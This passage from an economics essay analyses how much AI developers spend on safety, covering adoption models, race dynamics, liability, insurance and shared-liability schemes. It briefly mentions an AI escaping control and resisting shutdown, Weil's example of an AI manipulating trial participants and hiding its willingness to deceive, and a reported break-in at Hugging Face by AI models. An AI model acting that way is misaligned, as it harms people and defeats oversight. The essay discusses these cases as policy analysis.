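μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

where μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5% a year. That is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology first where a disaster would do least damage and let the other sectors follow as it grows more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back and that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Adoption then takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

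If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. A more promising technology should spread more slowly here because the damage it could do is assumed to rise in proportion to its capability, and because a short delay loses little of a benefit that will keep growing for a very long time. It should spread faster in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output.

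The slowness also comes partly from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At the lower growth rate, it is only 13% better after 20 years, so society gives up little by waiting. Society would lose more by delaying an AI model that was already much better than its alternatives at release.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that society learns about harm by adopting a technology, not from the passage of time alone. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. If half the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, there is a 50% chance that the harm is discovered before the second. If the whole economy adopts it, discovery is certain.

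Without any learning, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d. If it can learn through use and then reverse course, it should adopt immediately whenever

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ now stands for the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expected payoffs give a plus.) This limit is higher than b/d, so society should sometimes accept an expected loss now in order to find out whether the technology is safe.

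The table uses the same payoffs with invented values. The benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the second period counts 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting any harm even if no one uses the technology. The entries show what share of the economy should adopt the technology in the first period.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
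|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

At a 20% probability of harm, whether society should adopt the technology everywhere, partly or not at all depends only on how society learns and whether it can reverse adoption. The main dispute is therefore over whether society must use the technology to learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it need not, because people may recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use could teach society something, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. Gans accepts that irreversibility can justify caution even when learning does require use.

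Each assumption fits some harms better than others. A laboratory can find out whether a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus, but not easily how students will study, or what voters will believe, once everyone around them uses the model. Gans points out that laboratory tests tend to reveal a technology's direct effects and miss how people adapt to it. For harms that depend on how people adapt, a longer delay before release may keep the model's services from people without adding much knowledge.

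### Which catastrophes cannot be reversed

Abandoning a harmful technology does not undo the damage it has already done. Even in the most favourable case in Gans, the technology does its full damage in the first period, and society only avoids suffering it again in the second. That may be tolerable for fraud, because a developer that keeps its model on its own online service can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, and the losses in the meantime are limited.

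An epidemic engineered with a model's help would keep spreading after the developer switched the model off. If someone has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has published them, nobody can recall every copy. An AI system that had escaped human control might stop people from switching it off. Ordinary uses may also be slow to reverse, because a hospital that has replaced staff and software with an AI system can't bring them back in a day.

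Learning through use also works badly for rare catastrophes. Like a short record of safe releases, a first year without accidents is weak evidence that a catastrophe won't happen, unless smaller accidents with the same causes would have come first. Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity, where small accidents are common, rather than extinction.

A limited release is a compromise between full release and delay, and approval rules can require one. It works best when the danger grows with the number of users, and much less well when a single malicious user could cause the catastrophe.

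### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A developer can also learn faster by moving computing power into safety research from other uses. In a paper dated November 2026, the economist Li Gan models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, where the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

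The risk of catastrophe in each month is

[h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the lab's models and F′ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h, is the risk from spending a month at a given level of capability, and k is the risk from moving up to the next. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both. Slower capability research means more months at each level, which adds risk, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the lab reaches the most dangerous levels.

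A regulator wants the largest possible fall in risk without customers losing more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. The extra compute for safety can come from customers, which delays no new models, or from capability research, where each percentage point taken delays the end of the 18-month race by about three days. That delay gives more time for learning, so a point taken from research removes 25% more risk than a point taken from customers.

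Which source involves the smaller loss depends on what customers gain when the race ends. Capability research then no longer needs its half of the compute. If customers can use all of it at once, their share rises to 95%, and every day of delay postpones a large improvement. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because it suits training better than serving customers, they lose little from a delay. The table uses Gan's figures for a lab that has already moved as much compute from customers to safety as the regulator allows, which leaves customers with 35.2%.

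| Customers' share after the race | Gain in services when the race ends | Risk removed per unit of lost services, customers pay | Risk removed per unit of lost services, research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 63.5% | 34% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The threshold is therefore 63.5%. If customers will get more than that share of the compute once the race ends, taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. The reverse is true if they will get less.

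If the extra compute for safety is taken from customers, raising the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the extra safety work at the start lowers it to 51% for the same total loss to customers, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk and customers miss compute less while models are still weak. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Both reductions remove about half of the cumulative hazard, which is the risk at each moment summed over the 18 months.

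These probabilities are assumptions or results calculated from them, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, as in that example. The fall to 51% depends on this assumed productivity, and nobody has measured how much risk a unit of safety compute removes.

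The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If three quarters of safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated compute, compared with half in the main scenario, the threshold rises to 75%. This makes slowing research more attractive, much as it is for Acemoglu and Lensman. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the threshold falls to 38%, because slower research then mainly prolongs the danger. The threshold also depends on how quickly the value of extra services diminishes. Gan assumes that quadrupling a service doubles its value. If quadrupling it raised its value by only about 40%, research would be the cheaper source of compute however much customers could use.

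The better source of extra safety compute also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64%, cutting it loses little enough to make it the better source in every case. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% also covers free users, safety work and the company's internal use, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

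The 11.5% that customers give up is a policy choice, not a result of the model, but break-even analysis can test it. Giving up about 2.1 months of services cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which reduces expected harm by $240 billion. The sacrifice is worthwhile unless a month of the lab's services is worth more than about $115 billion to its customers. In the 25% case, the break-even figure is about $54 billion. Anthropic's customers paid it about $2.7 billion a month in early 2026, so in either case the regulator could ask for a much larger sacrifice, even if the services were worth several times their price.

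## Why a developer's own calculation gives a smaller figure

A developer can apply the marginal rule correctly to its own losses and still spend too little on safety, because it has no financial reason to count harm it will never pay for.

### The most a company can lose

Suppose the developer in the example release is worth $200 billion and can lose no more than that. Without safety work, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it all, so its own expected loss is $200 million, compared with $1 billion for society. The first dollar of safety work reduces the company's expected loss by $2 and society's by $10. The company's best budget for itself is k·ln 2, or $69 million, which halves the risk and leaves society with $500 million of expected harm.

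Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. A judgment-proof firm has assets smaller than the damage it could cause, so no court can make it pay in full.

| Most the company can lose | Its safety budget | Expected harm left to society | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn or less | $0 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $200bn | $69m | $500m | $569m |
| $400bn | $139m | $250m | $389m |
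| $800bn | $208m | $125m | $333m |
| $1 trillion | $230m | $100m | $330m |

The table assumes that victims always win in court. If they had only an even chance, the company with $200 billion to lose would spend nothing.

The company's budget also stops rising with the size of the harm. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, society's best budget rises to $461 million, but the company still spends $69 million. The company gains nothing from making a catastrophe smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. At the starting risk, a safeguard that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would be worth $500 million to society and nothing to the company.

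The same problem makes the release test too lenient. After spending $69 million on safety, the company still expects to lose $100 million itself, so it will start the project for any profit above $169 million. Society would need benefits of at least $569 million to justify a release with so little safety work.

Dean Ball helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In 2026 he used Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, as an example. If someone used one of its models in a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, he said, the company would be far past insolvency. He concluded that a company has little incentive to avoid such a catastrophe if doing so is expensive today.

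Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball and quantifies the incentive. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, society's expected loss is $500 million. Baker assumes that a $400 billion claim would be enough to bankrupt the company, since much of its value is goodwill, so the company's expected loss is $40 million. With a risk-reduction curve of the same shape as the original one in the example, the company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million.

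Baker probably understates the company's incentive. A $400 billion claim that bankrupts an $800 billion company costs its owners the whole $800 billion, including goodwill. Their expected loss is then $80 million, and the company would spend about $19 million. Baker also says this company's spending would leave society with $122 million of expected harm, but his other figures imply about $109 million. With either correction, the company would still spend less than is best for society.

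Richer companies have more to lose, so they count more of the harm. By October 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company worth that much would count the example's $1 trillion catastrophe in full, but not a much larger one. For the earlier release with a 1 in 9,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, a value of $10 million per life justified a budget of $913 million. A company with $2 trillion to lose would spend only $80 million on that release, leaving more than $400 billion of expected harm.

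### Whether fear for their own lives is enough

Some critics of the market-failure argument doubt that developers would race towards a risk of extinction if they understood it, because the people who run AI companies would die too.

Suppose the example's catastrophe were extinction, with the same starting risk of 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per life, the best budget for society would be about $1.4 billion. Suppose the company's leaders count only 10,000 lives, their own and those of their colleagues and families. At the same value per life, that adds $100 billion to the $200 billion they could lose in money, and the company's budget rises from $69 million to $110 million. If they valued those lives at $100 million each, the budget would rise to $248 million, still less than a fifth of the best budget for society.

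An executive's fear for his own life is an even weaker incentive to spend on safety. If he values his life at $100 million, he would pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and he may gain far more than that from the release.

Fear of death adds almost nothing to the company's stake when the catastrophe is smaller. The $1 trillion catastrophe in the example corresponds to 100,000 deaths. If those deaths were spread randomly across the world's population, the company would expect to lose about 0.12 of its 10,000 people, which adds $1.2 million to a stake of $200 billion. A developer's leaders might even benefit from some catastrophes, such as one that gave lasting political power to whoever controlled the AI. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that the people who decide on deployment will accept too much risk because they don't fully count the victims of an AI-enabled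 totalitarian state or the future lives that extinction would prevent. In a lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because they neglect future generations.

People at the companies keep building systems that they think might kill them. Hubinger, with his estimate of more than 10%, is one of them, and Common Dreams reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls such conduct "capitalist nihilism", though these people may instead believe that their work lowers the risk.

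Ignorance is a separate problem from externality, as the critics say. A developer that would pay for the whole $1 trillion but believed the starting risk was 1 in 10,000, when it was actually 1 in 1,000, would also spend nothing on safety, because its first dollar would seem to reduce the expected harm by only a dollar. Better tests might correct that mistake, but making the developer pay for more of the harm would not do so by itself.

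Reputation gives developers another reason to be careful, but it doesn't raise the limit on their losses, because it is already part of what a company is worth. Reputation matters more for smaller accidents. If an accident did $1 billion of damage and drove away customers worth $20 billion, the company would have reason to spend more on preventing it than the damage alone would justify. Concern for reputation may therefore shift safety spending towards preventing visible accidents that a company would survive.

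There is some evidence that developers accept costs for safety. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) recounts that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave it first to chosen partners. Amodei lists that delay and very strict filters on biology among the company's sacrifices. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the sacrifices on his list were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

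### What a race does to the budget

Competition makes delay more expensive to the company than to the public. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers have only a few months after release before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay makes it harder to recover a model's cost. Suppose each $100 million of safety work delays the example release long enough for the company to lose $50 million of profit to rivals. Each dollar of safety work then costs the company $1.50, and the budget of the company with $200 billion to lose falls from $69 million to $29 million. If the rivals' models are just as good, the right budget for society is still about $230 million.

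Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Common Dreams argues that this creates a powerful incentive against any pause. The company owes the non-cancellable part whether or not it pauses, so the commitment doesn't change the cost of a delay. But it could mean that a long delay threatens the company with bankruptcy, and a company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a catastrophe.

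Economists have built models of such races. In an early one, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, and a disaster costs every developer something. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

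s = A·X^α·p^(−θ)

where X is the compute it spends on safety, p is its performance and A is how productive its safety work is. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance itself grows with compute raised to the power β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A developer that doubles its compute for both safety and performance lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16%. To keep those odds the same while doubling its performance compute, it has to multiply its safety compute by 2.8. The risk of disaster can therefore rise even when the developer spends more on safety. If θ were below 1, doubling both would make the system safer.

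*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

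A simpler, invented race produces both results. Each company chooses what share of its effort to put into speed. Its chance of winning is its effort on speed divided by the total effort all companies put into speed. If it wins, the chance of a catastrophe equals the share it chose. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every company loses 100 if there is one. With n companies, each does best to put (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its effort into speed if the others do the same.

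| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Average result for each company | Result for one that drops out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

In the hypothetical race with five companies, each expects to be worse off by racing but would be worse off still if it dropped out, since the catastrophe would hit it anyway. If all five agreed to put very little effort into speed, each would keep its one in five chance of winning and the danger would almost disappear, though the example ignores any losses from slower progress. Bueno de Mesquita suggests, according to UChicago Harris (2026), that this may be why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Rules that bind every company reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety.

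*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker conclusion that a catastrophe of any size has no effect on the racers' decisions if it would hit them all equally. That follows if the danger is the same whoever deploys first. But in the invented race, a company's own care changes the danger, so the size of the loss still matters. If each company lost 1,000 instead of 100 in a catastrophe, two companies would cut the risk from 20% to about 4%.

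Others deny that racing is rational. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race fits this model, arguing that racing adds risks, that its advocates may overestimate the prize, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also challenges the claim that rivals will build the technology if we don't, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom.

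Whether a company is tempted to race depends heavily on its estimate of the risk. Suppose a company that races alone faces a fixed risk of catastrophe, gaining 100 if it avoids one and losing 100 if it doesn't. At a risk of 20%, racing alone has an expected value of 60, so the company is tempted even if everyone else holds back. At 60%, the expected value is −20, and a company that trusted its rivals to hold back would not want to race. At the higher risk, companies need trust more than punishment, though trust may be hard to build when they can't see one another's work.

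A company can try to go first by making its own commitment, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if the commitment is credible. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

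### Release dates, waiting periods and minimum standards

Qi's own model, in a preliminary paper without peer review, concerns when to release instead of how much to spend. A model's quality t years into development is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

Harm from release is (1 − q)², where q is the model's quality, so a better model is safer. The first of two companies to release takes a share α of the market, and both discount the future at rate r.

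With invented values of 1 for γ, 10% a year for r and 60% for α, a company with no rival would wait 29 months and release at 91% of the maximum quality. Two rivals would release after about 9 months, at 51%, because each fears that the other will go first. A planner who gave harm a weight of 1 would wait 32 months. In this example, most of the hurry comes from competition and little from ignoring harm to outsiders. But this result assumes that quality and safety rise together, and a model that gets better at writing software may also get better at attacking it.

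Qi then considers a rule that makes a company wait for a fixed period between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement. Under Qi's formula, a three-month wait leads both companies to announce three months earlier and release on the same date as before. Quality falls to 37%, and the harm rises by about 65%.

This result does not seem to follow from the model's assumptions. A three-month wait for everyone reduces the value of leading and of following by the same proportion, so it gives neither company a new reason to hurry. They should still announce after about 9 months, at 51% quality, and release at about 12 months. The wait would then do little good or harm in the model, where a review never uncovers a danger.

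A better-supported finding is that a minimum quality standard works. If regulators forbid release below 93% quality, neither company can gain by hurrying, and both release at the planner's date. They also spend the extra months improving their models instead of leaving them unchanged until release. But regulators must be able to measure whether a model meets the standard. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI law, and that a vague standard may have the same effect as a delay.

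### When competition improves safety

Competition can also raise safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Unsafe answers cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

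Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because part of what each gains comes from its rivals. In an example based on his formulas, two agencies offer services that are close substitutes, and their costs are half the highest price any customer would pay. If one agency cuts its costs by a tenth through safer answers, its profit rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%, so more than a third of its gain comes at the rival's expense.

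A developer may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose safety training that costs $30 million would save ten agencies using the model $6 million each. If bargaining gives the developer 40% of the $60 million saved, it would receive $24 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. Each agency can also train the model on examples closer to its own business, but that protects only its own customers, while the developer's training would protect the customers of all ten agencies.

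Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic or unqualified advice. The agencies in the model bear the cost of those errors, so they have reason to pay to reduce them. An engineered epidemic would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the agency or the provider, and neither could attract many customers by making one less likely. Competition may therefore reduce the smaller errors without protecting outsiders from a catastrophe.

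### The rival who would release anyway

Persuasion attributes the same motive to all the leading developers: "If I don't build it, someone else will." Under the argument from marginal risk, a developer therefore counts only the danger that its own release adds to what rivals would create anyway.

Suppose three quarters of the risk in the example would arise even if the developer did not release its model. Only $250 million of expected harm then depends on this release, and the first dollar of safety work removes $2.50 of harm instead of $10. The best safety budget falls from $230 million to $92 million, even for a developer that cares about everyone.

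The argument is sound when developers' risks are separate. If four developers each add a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe, each should spend $92 million on reducing the risk it adds, and a planner in charge of all four would choose the same budgets.

When the risks overlap, however, each developer may count none of the harm as its own. In the earlier case, either of two developers' models would be enough for an attack, so each developer can truthfully claim that the whole risk would exist without it. Both therefore spend nothing, and $1 billion of expected harm remains. If they acted together, each would spend $161 million, the expected harm would fall to $200 million, and the total cost to society, including the spending, would fall from $1 billion to $522 million. Neither can achieve this alone, because attackers would use the other model. A developer may therefore be right that its own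 restraint would be useless, but that is a reason to seek an agreement or a law rather than accept the danger.

The claim about rivals also needs evidence. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the danger during those months comes from this developer alone.

Fear of dying is also less likely to restrain a company's staff when rivals create much of the danger. If three quarters of the risk of extinction comes from rivals whatever the company does, its staff can protect themselves only against the remaining quarter.

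Judging each model's danger against that of its rivals also lets the accepted level of danger rise. Suppose every developer may release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on sale. After 20 releases, the newest model could be 6.7 times as dangerous as the most dangerous model on sale at the start, without any developer breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' safety frameworks judge risk relative to competitors.

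Some developers claim that their presence makes rivals safer. thezvi reports Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic's lead reduced the $750 million of expected harm from rivals by a tenth, the $75 million reduction would count as a benefit in the release test. This benefit would justify less safety work only if that work threatened the lead. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument.

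## Liability, insurance, taxes and approval rules

In the example release, a developer with $200 billion to lose spends $69 million on safety, but the best budget for society is $230 million. Governments can try to close that gap by making developers pay for harm after it happens, requiring them to insure against it, taxing the risk in advance, or forbidding release until a regulator approves.

### Negligence and strict liability

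A developer pays for harm under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If courts knew the right level of care and the developer could pay in full, either rule would lead it to spend $230 million on safety. Only strict liability would also make it count the remaining $100 million of expected harm when deciding whether to release.

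A negligence rule can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay damages in full. Suppose a court treats $230 million of safety work as reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer with $400 billion to lose would spend $139 million on safety and expect to lose another $100 million in damages, a total of $239 million. Under negligence, it would spend the full $230 million to avoid all damages. A company with less than about $368 billion to lose would find it cheaper to fall short of the standard and risk bankruptcy.

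This advantage depends on the court demanding $230 million of care, and courts may ask for much less. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that does the standard training, red-teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable if someone then gets round its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. If standard practice in the example costs $50 million, the developer has no reason to spend more, and $607 million of expected harm remains.

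Victims may also struggle to prove negligence when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts adapt the malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence cases. The doctrine lets a victim use the way a product failed as evidence of a defect. Weil would apply strict liability instead, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

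An investor in an AI company could object that strict liability makes the company pay for all the harm while others keep much of the benefit. Suppose the example release would bring $400 million of benefits, of which the company receives $300 million. After $230 million of safety work and $100 million of remaining expected harm, society would gain $70 million, but the company would lose $30 million and so would cancel the release. Weil replies that liability slows development only when expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want caution. He expects customers to pay some of the cost through higher prices. His reply is weaker for benefits that nobody pays the company for, such as discoveries that other firms can copy.

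### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over twelve months.

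Victims could claim the full sum from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. Ordinary users and firms that only host the model or build on it would be exempt from this liability, and developers could not use contracts to pass the damages on to them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. A developer that published the model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version.

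The bill could greatly increase safety spending by a company that now expects to win in court. If it raised the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the company with $200 billion to lose would go from spending nothing to spending $69 million. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money, so it gives this company no reason to raise its spending further, to $230 million. Victims of an accident that kills 99 people and stays below the bill's other thresholds would still have to rely on existing law.

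Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that supporters of strict liability overlook its effect on insurance costs. Many accident victims already have health insurance, and the developer's liability insurance would often cover the same injuries again. Customers pay for both policies, because the product's price includes the cost of the developer's insurance. If strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year but raised customers' insurance costs by $15 million a year, they would be worse off.

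In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue nevertheless favours liability without fault for physical harms, partly because companies respond to the threat of a loss, while consumers' biases keep them from doing so. Geistfeld's objection is most persuasive for common injuries to insured customers. In a catastrophe, most victims would not be customers, and their own insurers might fail too.

Strict liability can even discourage safety work if it applies whenever a safety feature fails. A second article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026), describes a rule under which a product malfunctions whenever it departs from what its maker evidently intended. A developer that adds a filter evidently intends it to block harmful content, so it would be liable for every failure of the filter, however careful the design. A rival without a filter would avoid this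 liability. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". The model bill avoids the problem for catastrophes because it would make a developer liable for them with or without a filter.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by collecting some of the money before a catastrophe. If an AI system did modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would award compensation plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might also count as a near miss.

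Suppose that ten near misses occur for every catastrophe in the example release, so that the chance of a near miss starts at 1 in 100. A catastrophe would cost the company its $200 billion and cause another $800 billion of harm that the company doesn't count. If a court charged the company $80 billion in punitive damages for a near miss, its total expected loss would be $1 billion, the same as society's. If safety work reduces both risks at the same rate, the company's best budget is then $230 million. But a court would have to be willing to award $80 billion over a modest accident. With only two near misses per catastrophe, the award would have to be $400 billion, which is more than the company has.

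Weil explains that 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten per catastrophe would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and did $8.3 quadrillion of harm, and the company responsible had $200 billion to lose, covering the harm would take about 41,500 near misses per catastrophe. If near misses are rare, Weil accepts that society may need approval rules like those for new drugs.

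A company might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If $10 million of extra training halved the near misses in the example but did nothing else, it would save the company $400 million in expected damages. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this problem and says he would make the damages depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of near miss also reduces the uninsurable risk. Courts would then have to estimate that effect as well as the size of the risk.

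Chen and Hua find a similar limit in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They model products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause both ordinary accidents and an extreme harm too large for companies to be held fully liable. Making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving their products too much autonomy. If research reduces AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead to the best levels of both autonomy and research. But in the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they conclude that liability can't reach full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk, and that regulations limiting that risk can do better.

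Raising the damages for ordinary accidents can persuade a company to pay for safety research only if the research also reduces those accidents. Suppose a model's ordinary accidents have an expected cost of $100 million, and its risk of catastrophe is the one in the example. A $50 million research project would reduce both by a tenth. Society would save $110 million, but the company with $200 billion to lose would save only $30 million, so it would not pay for the project. If courts quadrupled the damages for ordinary accidents, the company would save $60 million and would go ahead. If the project reduced only the risk of catastrophe, the company would save $20 million whatever the damages for ordinary accidents, so it still would not pay for the project.

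Liability also misses some harms that involve neither bankruptcy nor extreme risk. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI interference in an election, or over a developer's published methods leading its rivals to rush out careless products. Victims may also be unable to collect from a company with few assets in their country. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) summarises the contrary view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments adopt meaningful regulation. Weil wants liability to remain central because it addresses the externality directly.

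### Making developers pay for one another's catastrophes

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the scheme on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed member.

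Suppose five developers have $200 billion each and would share the example's $1 trillion loss equally. The developer planning the release can lose only $200 billion, so acting alone it still spends $69 million. At that point, one more dollar would reduce expected harm by $5, $1 for the developer and $1 for each of the others. None of the five would gain by paying for more safety work alone, but together they would gain by raising the budget to $230 million. Five companies can negotiate with one another far more easily than millions of potential victims can with a developer.

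Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share alignment tools and perhaps insure one another, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. But companies that guard their secrets would have to let rivals inspect their safety work. If the formula for dividing the cost relied mainly on computing power, a developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model but not by building a better safeguard.

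A developer might also take more risks because others would pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the others only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money. He would allow exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough. The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurance could increase safety spending if insurers charged less for a safer model. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also presents it as a way to share AI's risks and benefits more fairly. Suppose the law requires the developer in the example to carry $1 trillion of cover, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the claims it expects to pay. The premium is $1 billion if the developer spends nothing on safety and $100 million if it spends $230 million. The developer therefore chooses the safety budget that is best for society,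 even if its own assets are small. Weil's proposals include insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a pre-talk summary by Harvard College (2026).

The premium would also put a price on a harm that otherwise has none. If the insurer charged $120 million and kept a quarter for expenses and profit, it would expect to pay $90 million in claims, which implies a risk of about 1 in 11,000. A developer that claimed a risk of 1 in a million would then have to explain why its estimate was so much lower than the insurer's.

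Real insurance policies limit what the insurer will pay. With a limit of $1 billion, the insurer pays the same after a $1 billion accident as after a $1 trillion catastrophe. The premium is therefore almost no guide to how likely the larger event is, and it gives the developer no reason to prevent harm beyond $1 billion. An insurer that promised the full $1 trillion might not have the money. It would also need to check the developer's safety work so that it could charge less for better work.

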